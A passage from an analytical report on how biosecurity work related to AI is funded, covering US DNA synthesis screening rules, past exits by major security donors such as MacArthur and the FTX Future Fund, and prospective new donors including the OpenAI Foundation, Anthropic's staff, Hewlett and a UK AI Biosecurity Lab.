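*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage, quotes experts who found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt, who helped develop SecureDNA, pointed out that an attacker could order pieces shorter than 50 letters from several companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

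Britain and the European Union had no comparable duty in force by mid-2026. The British government has made mandatory screening a priority in its biosecurity strategy. The proposed EU Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly loosens regulation, includes screening, and IBBIS expects the requirements to arrive in early 2027. American rules already have some effect abroad. IFP describes a German company that bought a premium screening tool because its customers could qualify for US research grants only if their supplier screened.

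### Ways to pay after the first grant

With user fees, each DNA customer would pay for the checks, but pathogen detection has no comparable customer to charge. American airline passengers already pay $5.60 per one-way trip for security screening, about 2% of an average domestic fare. An AI-assisted check at $1.18 would add roughly 0.6% to 1.7% to the price of a typical gene order, compared with 7% to 20% for a human reviewer. But airlines don't lose passengers to rivals that skip security, because the law applies to all of them. The start-up safely.bio, which is building software for customer checks, says in Manifund's *safely.bio customer screening for DNA synthesis providers* that sellers see such checks as "cost without commercial upside". It had raised less than $60,000 in grants and warned that it might run out of money if regulation didn't arrive.

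In an industry consortium, companies share the cost of something they all need. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which IBBIS hosts, has classified more than 1.1 million sequences so that sellers can agree on what counts as dangerous. It has more than 30 member organizations, including the makers of all the major screening tools. According to Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, members together pay over $100,000 a year, and Sentinel Bio has matched their fees.

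These fees aren't enough. The consortium had money only until the end of 2026 and was seeking $162,500 to keep going through 2027, or $539,800 to have its standards ready for new laws by the middle of that year. Fees amount to about a fifth of the larger sum. A company can also benefit from a shared standard without paying for it, which is a smaller version of the problem the consortium is trying to solve. Members that do pay may prefer a list that flags few of their customers' orders.

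A legal mandate creates steady demand for screening, but only tools that charge earn money from it. SecureDNA is free, so if every DNA seller in America switched to it, its developers would have more users to support and no more income. They could keep the tool free for small companies and charge large ones, or ask the government to pay. Otherwise the new policy could leave donors subsidizing software that profitable companies use to meet a legal requirement. Some of those companies will buy commercial tools instead, which would reduce the burden on donors but might leave fewer people maintaining the free ones.

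Under a government contract, an agency buys the service for everyone. This suits detection best, because a health department can act on a warning and can raise money through taxes. The sums needn't be a barrier. Pannu mentioned a $47 million federal contract for Ginkgo Bioworks to build an automated microbiology laboratory, nearly three times SecureBio's grant. But government funding is politically vulnerable. Congress can refuse to renew it, and an administration may cut off money Congress has already approved, as the Trump administration did when it dismantled USAID in 2025. NTI notes that NIST's new screening duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

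An endowment is a sum that the owner invests permanently, spending only part of the return. If a tool could safely spend 4% a year, it would need 25 times its annual cost:

| Annual cost | Endowment needed |
|---|---|
| SecureDNA prototype's computing, $8,000 | $200,000 |
| The sequence consortium's full request for 2027, $539,800 | $13.5 million |
| SecureBio's year of expanded detection, $17.2 million | $430 million |
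| Snyder-Beattie's upper figure for detection, $100 million | $2.5 billion |

A rich donor could easily endow the consortium, but an endowment for national detection would cost several times what Coefficient Giving spent on all biosecurity in 2024, 2025 and most of 2026 combined. Even a large founding gift may not fund all of an organization's work. Ted Turner pledged $250 million when NTI was founded in 2001, which helped to build a lasting organization, but NTI's biosecurity programme still needed substantial grants from another donor.

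An endowment could also outlast the usefulness of DNA screening. Scientists are getting better at assembling genomes from short pieces of DNA, so screening only whole genes is becoming less useful. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, and that Sentinel Bio might then make it a lower priority.

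Their caution is sensible, but it shows the trouble with relying on permanent philanthropy, where a donor keeps renewing its grants. A group can't easily offer someone a long-term job if its main donor may stop funding it. Coefficient Giving had already made detection a lower priority while SecureBio was expanding its detection work. Donors also tend to prefer new projects to maintaining existing ones, which may explain IBBIS's difficulty in paying for Commec.

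Even a committed donor can disrupt a small group by hiring its staff. Sentinel Bio hired Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building Commec, from IBBIS to run its programme on DNA security. She may do more good there, since she can direct money to every part of the problem. But IFP counted fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on DNA synthesis security, so experienced staff are hard for IBBIS to replace.

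### Does government adopt what philanthropy has proved?

Many donors hope to pay for a tool until it works and then let the government take over. IFP makes a version of this argument, saying that free tools make a mandate easier to pass because politicians can see that complying won't cost industry much.

The job of keeping a public list of companies that screen has nearly moved from a donor-supported center to the government. Under the 2024 framework, sellers declared their own compliance, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, built an online tracker of those declarations. The health department will now keep an official list of approved suppliers, and NIST will verify the screening systems, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

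Test orders have followed a similar path. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes how the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American nonprofit, set out to place orders with DNA companies and see which ones noticed a problem. Sentinel Bio's staff worked with the consortium on one such study. NIST must now test screeners and suppliers itself. In both cases the government has accepted the job, though NIST still doesn't know whether it will have the money.

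Philanthropy deserves only part of the credit for DNA screening. Private groups developed screening software for DNA companies in the mid-2000s, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. That was about a decade before Open Philanthropy began its biosecurity programme. The government took some 20 years after the software appeared to require verified screening, far longer than a three-year start-up grant lasts, and the requirement still covers only federally funded buyers.

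Metagenomic detection has not moved from philanthropic to government funding. SecureBio has had support from Open Philanthropy for years and considers the basic method proven, but it turned to another philanthropist for its largest expansion. The government may be waiting for faster results. A more worrying explanation is that screening rules leave most of the spending to others, whereas the government would have to pay for a detection network's consumables and staff every week. If that is the main obstacle, a successful year at SecureBio will strengthen the case for public funding but won't secure it.

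Reliable donors can also delay the handover, since an agency has little reason to pay for something it already gets free. Sentinel Bio's offer to the sequence consortium, to match up to $175,000 of industry contributions, is a promising way around this. IBBIS had claimed more than 80% of the match by the autumn of 2026. A donor could similarly match a state health department's spending on sequencing for a few years, with the donor's share falling each year. If no state accepted, donors would learn that before building a national network that nobody else was willing to run.

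## What happened when large security donors left

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a major private donor to biosecurity, funded work in the field from 2000 to 2010 and then stopped. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, the MacArthur Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation have since closed their own security programmes, and the FTX Future Fund collapsed less than nine months after its launch.

### Sloan and Skoll in biosecurity

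Sloan's biosecurity programme cost $44.1 million, according to the foundation's own history. It paid for Interpol's training on bioterrorism, a National Academies report on the misuse of biological research, and the Center for Biosecurity in Pittsburgh, which later became the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), Olsiewski, a Sloan programme director, said the foundation usually funded a subject for about ten years, so ending the programme followed its normal practice. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left biosecurity. Many of Sloan's former grantees were still at work.

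The biosecurity groups Sloan had funded could turn to the federal government, whose spending on biodefence grew more than twentyfold between 2000 and 2010. Sloan credits its own programme with some of that growth, but the anthrax attacks of 2001 surely mattered far more. Government grants and contracts kept the Pittsburgh centre open, though with less freedom than a foundation might have given it. Private funding took longer to recover. Open Philanthropy made its first biosecurity grant five years after Sloan left, and the Skoll fund gave fairly little in the meantime.

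Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, put $100 million into that fund to work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and three other threats. It deliberately closed in 2017. Its peace and security work moved into the Skoll Foundation, and its pandemic work became a separate organization, Ending Pandemics, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Join us in the Journey to Transformation*. Skoll had earlier announced $50 million for the pandemic programme, according to KFF's *Global Health Experts Call For Greater Focus On Implementation Science*. After COVID-19 arrived, his foundation committed another $100 million to fighting it and strengthening health systems (Skoll Foundation, 2021).

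The Skoll Global Threats Fund's exit caused little disruption because the same billionaire kept paying, so it is weak evidence of what happens when funding stops. The fund published a report on what it had learned, but Giving Evidence's *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017) called it "a weird read".

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

MacArthur had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. According to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), it gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, nearly a third of the $47 million a year that private donors spent on nuclear issues. MacArthur itself estimated its share at around 45%.

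The MacArthur Foundation emailed its grantees in February 2021 to say that it was leaving the field. It spent about $30 million, equal to two years of its usual giving, on a three-year closing programme. This included $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organizations that the rest of the field relied on. Grantees also received training, and MacArthur told other donors about the gaps it would leave, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. MacArthur had always described the programme it was ending as time-limited, but after decades of grants the decision still came as a surprise. "We certainly weren't expecting it," said John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

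Three years was not enough for most of the ten grantees to find replacement money. Nearly half had found some, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). A couple of grantees thought their organization or the field was in crisis, a couple were confident, and most were anxious but hopeful. Tierney's group expected to adjust because MacArthur supplied too little of its budget for the loss to threaten its survival.

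Toma, who had worked for an association of peace and security funders, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The evaluation contains only anecdotal evidence of this. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The interviews ended in July 2024, too early to show the full effect on jobs.

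Toma had expected the funding gap to be about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give $10 million a year to nuclear security. But Longview was counting on the FTX Future Fund, whose mid-2022 update lists $15 million for Longview to spend on nuclear weapons policy and other long-term issues. After the Future Fund collapsed, Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give in 2023. On Toma's figures, that would make the gap about $14.5 million, nearly three times her forecast.

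Open Philanthropy was concentrating on AI and biosecurity and did not replace MacArthur's funding. The Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear grantmaker, offered flexible grants and tried to bring the remaining groups together, but it could not match MacArthur's budget. The American government, which by Toma's figure was spending $63.4 billion a year on nuclear forces, had little reason to fund independent groups that criticize its weapons policy.

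### Did the grants fail?

A donor may also leave because its grants aren't working. MacArthur's goals were a more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a deal by 2030 on the materials used to make nuclear weapons. After it had spent $100.8 million on 228 grants, ORS Impact, a consultancy it hired to check its progress, found no "clear line of sight" to the longer-term goals and concluded that the nuclear system was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015. MacArthur could reasonably decide on that evidence to spend its money elsewhere.

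The same evaluation found progress on short-term goals and attributed the wider decline partly to weaker American leadership and worsening relations between countries. The MacArthur Foundation warned that using the findings to judge its grantees' work in general, or the whole field, would be "a misuse of this report". Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that experts had been trying to limit these materials since the 1960s, so it could be unrealistic to expect a transformation within five to ten years. The evaluation is good evidence that MacArthur chose goals its grantees couldn't reach in time, but much weaker evidence that the grantees were ineffective.

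It also doesn't fully explain the exit, since MacArthur could have dropped the two goals and kept funding the field. John Palfrey, who became the foundation's president in 2019, said it had to end programmes to change with the times and support a more diverse set of grantees.

Some people thought that losing MacArthur might do the field good. Toma was alarmed by the exit but argued that some groups should merge or close. She complained that donors keep favourite organizations on "philanthropic life-support", giving them enough to survive but too little to do well. Two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge. Some grantees also told the evaluators that a shake-up could be what the field needed.

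They had a point, because the same people had led the field for decades and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. MacArthur had set aside $5.5 million of its final funding to bring in new people and organizations. But when money runs short, an established director with other donors is more likely to stay in the field than a junior researcher on a temporary grant, whichever of them does better work. If the newcomers left first, the shake-up removed some of the people it was supposed to help.

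### Hewlett's decade in cyber policy

Hewlett's Cyber Initiative was larger and had a planned end. The foundation spent $163.6 million between 2014 and 2023 to create a field of people who understood both computer security and public policy. It was almost the only funder when it started, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned. In the later years it made larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer think tanks, and it paid consultants to help grantees prepare for its departure.

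About two-fifths of the money went to seven universities and colleges. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley received $15 million each at the start, and four institutions that mainly serve minority students received $5 million to $6 million each at the end. Many interviewees were confident that the academic programmes would last. Universities have tuition fees and other income, and students were enrolling in the new courses.

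The evaluators couldn't tell whether the think tanks and other nonprofits had enough money to survive, even though governments and companies were already spending heavily on cybersecurity. They wanted to protect their own networks and had less reason to pay for independent policy advice, which is a useful warning for AI-biosecurity. Georgetown's CSET, one of Hewlett's main think tank grantees, also had money from Open Philanthropy. Hewlett's departure would have done much more damage to a think tank with less support from other donors.

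Hewlett's large early grants may have made its exit harder. Some interviewees believed that the grants had discouraged other foundations, which saw no need to join, and that Hewlett should have approached those foundations as partners from the start. Hewlett predicted in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* that the field would "persist and thrive", though its own evaluators had been less confident about the think tanks. Less than three years later, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a new programme on security and emerging technology.

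### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund left without notice. It opened in late February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by the middle of the year had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Thirty of them, worth $30 million, were for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme spent that much in the whole of 2024.

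SecureBio received $1.2 million to hire staff for work on DNA screening, early warning and protective equipment. The fund also gave a recent law graduate $175,000 to work on biosecurity at the Johns Hopkins centre, approving the grant within 24 hours so that he could accept before another job offer expired. Fast approval helps people change careers, but here it also encouraged them to depend on a donor that was only a few months old.

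FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's 2023 summary of Reuters' reporting, some researchers never received the money they had been promised, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to. One doctoral student at Cambridge had to drop out, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

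American bankruptcy law can let a failed company recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. For FTX that period began in mid-August 2022, after many of the Future Fund's grants. But in February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, without saying whether it meant the fund's grantees. That July its administrators sued to recover more than $71 million from FTX's philanthropic and life science arms, according to The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* (2023). The money had gone into biotechnology companies between February and October 2022, so some of the payments were made well before the 90-day period. A nonprofit in this position can't tell how much of the money in its account it can keep.

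The biosecurity grantees who coped best probably had other donors. SecureBio had Open Philanthropy. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had won a separate $5 million grant from the FTX founder's family foundation for three years of reporting on pandemics and biosecurity, and later said it planned to continue the work with other resources (ProPublica, 2022). The doctoral student had no other major donor or established organization to help him.

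### Notice and replacement money

| Donor | Place in the field | Notice and parting support | Who paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan, biosecurity | $44 million over ten years | Usual ten-year cycle | Mostly the federal government |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | $100 million across five threats | Planned closure, with a spin-off | Skoll himself, in part |
| MacArthur, nuclear security | A third or more of private funding | Three years and $30 million | Nobody on the same scale |
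| Hewlett, cyber policy | Almost the only funder at first | Long-planned, with fundraising help | Universities; unclear for think tanks |
| FTX Future Fund, biosecurity | $30 million in about four months | None, then demands for repayment | Open Philanthropy, for some grantees |

Planned exits are kinder because they give people time to look for jobs and finish research, and nobody has to worry about a court taking the money back. But notice seems to help an organization survive mainly when it has another donor to ask. MacArthur gave three years' warning and still left a large gap, while SecureBio had no warning and kept growing because another donor already supported it. The conclusion about notice is tentative because five cases can't separate its effect from the other differences between these fields.

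Government spending on a subject doesn't guarantee a replacement for a departing donor either. After Sloan left, officials paid for the preparedness plans and biodefence research they wanted, but were much less likely to pay for independent criticism of nuclear policy. AI-biosecurity includes both kinds of work. A health department could take over an early warning system if it had the budget, but it probably wouldn't fund a think tank that criticizes its rules.

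### How Open Philanthropy has left other fields

Open Philanthropy's most generous exit was from criminal justice reform, one of its first programmes. In November 2021, after more than a year of internal discussion, it turned the programme into an independent organization, Just Impact. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, gave two main reasons. They thought that GiveWell's recommended charities did more good per dollar, and they hoped that an independent group could attract other donors. They also praised the team's work, so a programme can evidently lose its funding even when it does well.

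Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme had given away more than $130 million in six years, or about $22 million a year. Just Impact, run by the same staff, received about $50 million for 3.5 years (Open Philanthropy later listed the grant as $52 million), roughly two-thirds of the old annual rate. That grant was due to run out in about mid-2025. MacArthur, which had supplied a quarter of American foundations' criminal justice funding from 2014 to 2018, was planning to close its programme the same year. Both donors had given plenty of notice, but a group that relied on both could still have lost them at about the same time.

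The changes at Good Ventures in 2024 were smaller and more abrupt. In the statement that Berger passed on, the foundation said it was leaving areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one field, because its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and Berger apologized to grantees for the "negative surprise". He also called relying so heavily on one funder "a structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes.

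Good Ventures didn't publish a list, but people who followed its grants named wild animal welfare, farmed shrimp and insects, and the possible moral status of digital minds. In the comments on Berger's post for Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz wrote that each cause took some of his energy, which was harder to justify for causes he lacked conviction in, such as insect welfare. He was willing to worry about retaliation for his political work because he believed in that work.

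Several affected groups described the results in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The Shrimp Welfare Project had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80% to 90% of its money. Its existing grant ran until the end of 2025, and another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to cover the gap through 2026. The Navigation Fund also filled the gap at Wild Animal Initiative for the same period. Both arrangements were temporary and replaced one dominant donor with another. Other work on small animals still had no secure funding, and a group that teaches high-school students had found no replacement.

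In October 2025, about 16 months after the announcement, Good Ventures became open to funding research on digital minds again. That was good news for the researchers who remained, but those who had already found permanent jobs elsewhere might not have come back.

Moskovitz also admitted that FTX's arrival had made him worry less about the lack of other donors, because it had felt as though more were on the way. After FTX collapsed, he became "quite fixated" on the problem again.

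Coefficient Giving is unlikely to leave biosecurity soon, because it has been increasing its grants quickly. If it did leave, the criminal justice case suggests that it would keep paying for several years and might let its staff set up a new grantmaker. Paying two-thirds of $150 million a year for 3.5 years would cost about $350 million, seven times what Just Impact received at first. A gradual exit would cost even more as the programme grows and its grantees hire more people.

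It is more likely to drop particular kinds of work, as Good Ventures did in 2024. It has already made pathogen detection a lower priority. A group that works on detection can lose its main donor while total biosecurity funding is rising.

### Signs of a fragile organization

Reserves are the first thing to check, together with the largest funder's share of income. Suppose that an organization has enough savings to cover all its costs for m months, and its largest funder supplies a share s of its budget. If that funder stops paying and everything else stays the same, the savings last m / s months. Six months of reserves would last:

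- 24 months if the largest funder supplies 25%
- 10 months if it supplies 60%
- under 7 months if it supplies 90%

MacArthur's grantees had about three years to find new money, and only some of them did. An organization that gets 60% of its income from one donor would need almost 22 months of reserves to last three years without that donor and without cutting spending. Few donors like nonprofits to hold that much unspent money, so getting a smaller share of income from the main funder is more realistic protection.

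A group can't use restricted grants, such as the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio, as reserves for other work. It should also find out where its donors get their money. Longview's plans in nuclear security depended on FTX, though it had looked like an independent replacement for MacArthur.

The remaining sign is whether a public body would take over the work, which requires an agency with the duty and the budget to do it. DNA screening is closer to having such an agency than pathogen detection is, and independent policy research will probably never have one. Public funders can also withdraw. The Trump administration cancelled $766 million in contracts for vaccines against possible pandemic flu viruses, according to KFF Health News. That is about five times what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity in the first nine months of 2026.

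## Who could replace or balance the main donor

A full replacement for Coefficient Giving would have to give biosecurity more than $150 million a year for a long time. It would also have to pay for policy staff and software maintenance, which attract few donors. A donor that only balanced Coefficient Giving could be much smaller, as long as it was willing to fund people Coefficient Giving had turned down.

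### The OpenAI Foundation

In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants through its AI Resilience programme, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers biology, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people, so an equal split would give biology about $33 million. The foundation also expects to put $25 billion into AI Resilience and a separate programme on curing diseases "in the years ahead". If it spends that money evenly over ten years, 6% of one year's spending would match what Coefficient Giving granted to biosecurity in the first nine months of 2026.

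Zaremba wants defences that work against any pathogen, much as Snyder-Beattie does. The plan is to make dangerous expertise, equipment and materials harder to obtain, to find outbreaks early, and to improve protective equipment, indoor air and medical countermeasures. Coefficient Giving treats detection and broad countermeasures as lower priorities, so the foundation could fill that gap. It has begun to do so with its $17.2 million for SecureBio.

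Think tanks are less likely to get funding, because the biology part of the plan lists technologies and controls on materials and does not mention think tanks. A think tank that took the money would also have to explain it whenever it commented on OpenAI.

So far the OpenAI Foundation has announced much more for medicine and economics than for biosecurity. It committed $100 million to fighting Alzheimer's disease in April and $250 million to research on AI's economic effects in May (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). In September it added more than $125 million for public scientific datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen hope will speed up the search for treatments (2026, *Public Data for Health*). The SecureBio grant is about a seventh of that last amount. In late September the foundation still linked to Zaremba's June essay as its latest news on resilience, so it may have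 made other biosecurity grants that it had not yet described.

The datasets also put the foundation in the odd position of paying both to publish biological data and to guard against its misuse. One project it supports, on how the body absorbs drugs, looks harmless, but Coefficient Giving asked in its 2026 call whether a shortage of certain biological data is holding back dangerous AI models.

Zaremba spent more than a decade at OpenAI before taking over the programme. He told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and argued that people need to be resilient to what AI brings. A donor who expects AI to keep advancing will probably pay for sensors and masks more readily than for groups that want to slow AI down.

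OpenAI, the company, gives far less cash. Its grant to NTI came from a pool of $1 million for 14 organizations, Scientific American reported, or about $71,000 each if split equally. Each recipient could also get up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that sponsors access to the company's GPT-Rosalind model for trusted developers of biodefence tools. Credits and model access are useful to a team that already has staff, but they don't pay salaries.

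### Anthropic's founders, staff and fund

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave a market value to a much larger set of promised donations. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company has placed 5% of its shares in an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on November 23. About half of its staff take part in a share-donation scheme. The company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. One estimate put the staff's pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching shares at $53 billion. The seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their stakes was worth another $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share.

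None of this money has been committed to biosecurity yet. Anthropic says its fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and gives AI's effect on jobs as an example. The company owns the fund outright, so the fund would hardly be an independent source of income for an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying, which would exclude, for instance, a campaign for a DNA screening law.

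The founders' promises are less certain. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls them voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. After that, they have one less reason to delay, because giving away shares won't make them lose control of the company. A founder who gives away 98% of his or her shares can still help decide how the group's controlling vote is cast, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

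Donations from Anthropic employees will probably reach biosecurity first. Some employees already know the cause well through effective altruism. Transformer reported that nearly 30 employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. But many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Shares that go into donor-advised funds could then stay there for years, because the law sets no minimum yearly payout.

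The staff's pledges and the matching shares were worth about $70 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on November 23. If donors spread that over ten years, biosecurity would receive the following amounts each year:

| Share price | 0.5% goes to biosecurity | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $87.64 | $35 million | $140 million | $350 million |
| Half of that | $18 million | $70 million | $175 million |
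| A tenth of that | $4 million | $14 million | $35 million |

If employees gave 2% to biosecurity at the November price, they would nearly match Coefficient Giving's grants for the first nine months of 2026. The percentages are guesses, and the estimate depends on them as much as on the share price.

### If AI companies lose value

The founders' promise was worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February valuation, about $79 billion at the last private price before the listing, and $112 billion in November. It tripled in nine months without anyone promising a larger share of their wealth, and it could shrink just as easily. When the share price moves by $1, the combined value of promises by the company, its staff and its founders moves by about $3 billion, which is 20 times what Coefficient Giving had granted to biosecurity in 2026 by September.

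A crash would affect the OpenAI Foundation differently because its $25 billion promise is in dollars. The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $220 billion at the company's early 2026 valuation. An 80% fall would leave about $44 billion, still enough to keep the promise. But the foundation would have to sell more than half of its shares, and a board that expected prices to recover might prefer to wait.

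Even after a severe crash, these donors could afford to support biosecurity. The greater danger is that they would all postpone their gifts at the same time. Moskovitz's Anthropic stake would also lose value, and Coefficient Giving might become more cautious just as grantees turned to it for help. The companies are rivals, so one could prosper while the other declined, but a general loss of confidence in AI would hurt both.

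A repeat of the FTX collapse is less likely with gifts from Anthropic employees. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that recipients wouldn't face the demands for repayment that followed FTX's bankruptcy, because the donors earned their shares legitimately. A nonprofit could still run into trouble if it hired people expecting a promised gift that never arrived.

### Hewlett's five-year programme

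The Hewlett Foundation's money comes from the fortune of a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, so its giving doesn't depend on the success of one AI company. In July 2026 it announced a programme on emerging technology and security that aims to provide $100 million through 2031, or about $20 million a year. Hewlett wants to protect infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, reduce the security risks of new technologies, and help governments write rules for them. Biotechnology will share the money with AI and quantum computing, and may get only a few million dollars a year.

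Hewlett's programme could nonetheless bring in different people. Its first $10 million in exploratory grants went to institutions including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, neither of which is among Coefficient Giving's main biosecurity grantees. Hewlett planned to spend another $10 million on exploratory grants by the end of 2026. It intends to work with technology companies on shared priorities while keeping its independence.

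The $3.4 million grant to the University of Virginia shows how a fairly small donor can matter. According to the UVA School of Data Science, the researchers plan to recruit about 150 students in biology and related subjects and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory instructions with either a leading AI model or an ordinary web search. Scientists at the company Signature Science will score the instructions without knowing which group they came from, and test them in a laboratory using only harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

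The study will show whether a model helps people write instructions that work. Because professionals will do the laboratory work, it won't show whether a model makes beginners better at that work, which the trial by Hong and colleagues tried to measure. The team can then compare the results with the models' scores on written tests. If high scores turn out to predict little, much of the alarming evidence will look weaker. Companies and governments rely heavily on such scores, and Hewlett has no obvious stake in either answer.

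Five years is longer than most grants in this field last, but a detection network or a DNA screening tool needs to be maintained for longer. Eli Sugarman, who is leading the new programme through its start-up phase, once directed Hewlett's ten-year cyber programme. Sugarman will know how hard it was to tell whether think tanks could survive when Hewlett's funding ended.

### Britain's new laboratory and American budgets

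In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments" (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Only £100 million of this is public money. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can't use them to hire virologists.

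The government didn't say in its announcement how long the £100 million had to last. Spread over five years, it would come to £20 million a year, perhaps a sixth of what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity in nine months. The government also hadn't named a director, a site or a start date.

The lab will begin by looking for new biological threats and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. Britain's health security, defence research and medicines agencies will take part, so successful tools should have users inside government. A nonprofit like SecureBio has to find those users itself. Nothing in the plan suggests the lab will make grants to outside groups. It may even make it harder for them to hire for a while, because it will recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

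The lab will be an independent nonprofit, but its researchers may build their tools around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and then find it hard to switch. That dependence would matter less for vaccine research than for judging whether the models are dangerous. The AI Security Institute, a separate body, already tests models for the British government and received £120 million in the same spending package.

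The US government has by far the largest budget. It spent about $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023, and moving 1% of that to AI-biosecurity would provide $240 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving does. The Trump administration has recently tightened DNA screening rules, but it has not guaranteed NIST the money to enforce them and has cancelled large contracts for pandemic flu vaccines. Agencies are also more likely to pay for detection and screening than for independent policy advice.

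### Whether more donors would think differently

Several people who choose grants have worked for more than one of these donors. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to become one of two senior leaders directing the OpenAI Foundation's spending, according to *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants for Health, AI Safety* (Almeida, 2026). Christian Ruhl went from Founders Pledge to Coefficient Giving. Joshua Monrad has worked for both Effective Giving and Sentinel Bio. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, whose staff may become the field's largest new group of donors.

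These moves happen for the ordinary reason that few people know how to judge a biosecurity proposal. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own growth. A new donor that hired only newcomers would make more mistakes. Trefethen also runs the foundation's work on life sciences and disease, so that move is weak evidence about who will choose its biosecurity grants.

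New donors may let someone else choose what to fund. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* reports, from conversations with Anthropic employees, that most would rather find a fund manager they trust than compare charities. Coefficient Giving is an obvious choice, since it now runs funds that outside donors can join and seeks people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. If a thousand employees gave through it, the field's funding would look far more diverse, but the same few staff would still pick the projects.

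Transformer warned of group-think for this reason, noting that many organizations that monitor AI companies already employ people who see the world much as Anthropic's employees do. Coefficient Giving has asked for other funders of AI safety who could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". That is a creditable request from a dominant donor, but its advisory business makes it easier for new donors to follow its lead.

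Mixed funding can hide this kind of overlap. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, received money from Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI companies. The funders had no role in its design and did not review the paper before submission, which is good protection against interference. But *BioTIER* drew up its list of risks with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at MIT, and Open Philanthropy had funded all four institutions. These may well have been the best advisers available, but the additional funders did not bring in a separate set of experts.

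There is some evidence, however, that donors with a similar view of the danger can still disagree about what to fund. The OpenAI Foundation paid to expand pathogen detection after Coefficient Giving had made it a lower priority.

Hewlett and government agencies are more distant from effective altruism and better placed to support ideas that these two donors reject. Individual Anthropic employees could also do so if they made their own choices, since they don't have to defend each gift to a board. One test is whether new donors support applicants that Coefficient Giving rejected, but only the applicants and the donors currently have that information.

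### Coefficient Giving's share in 2026

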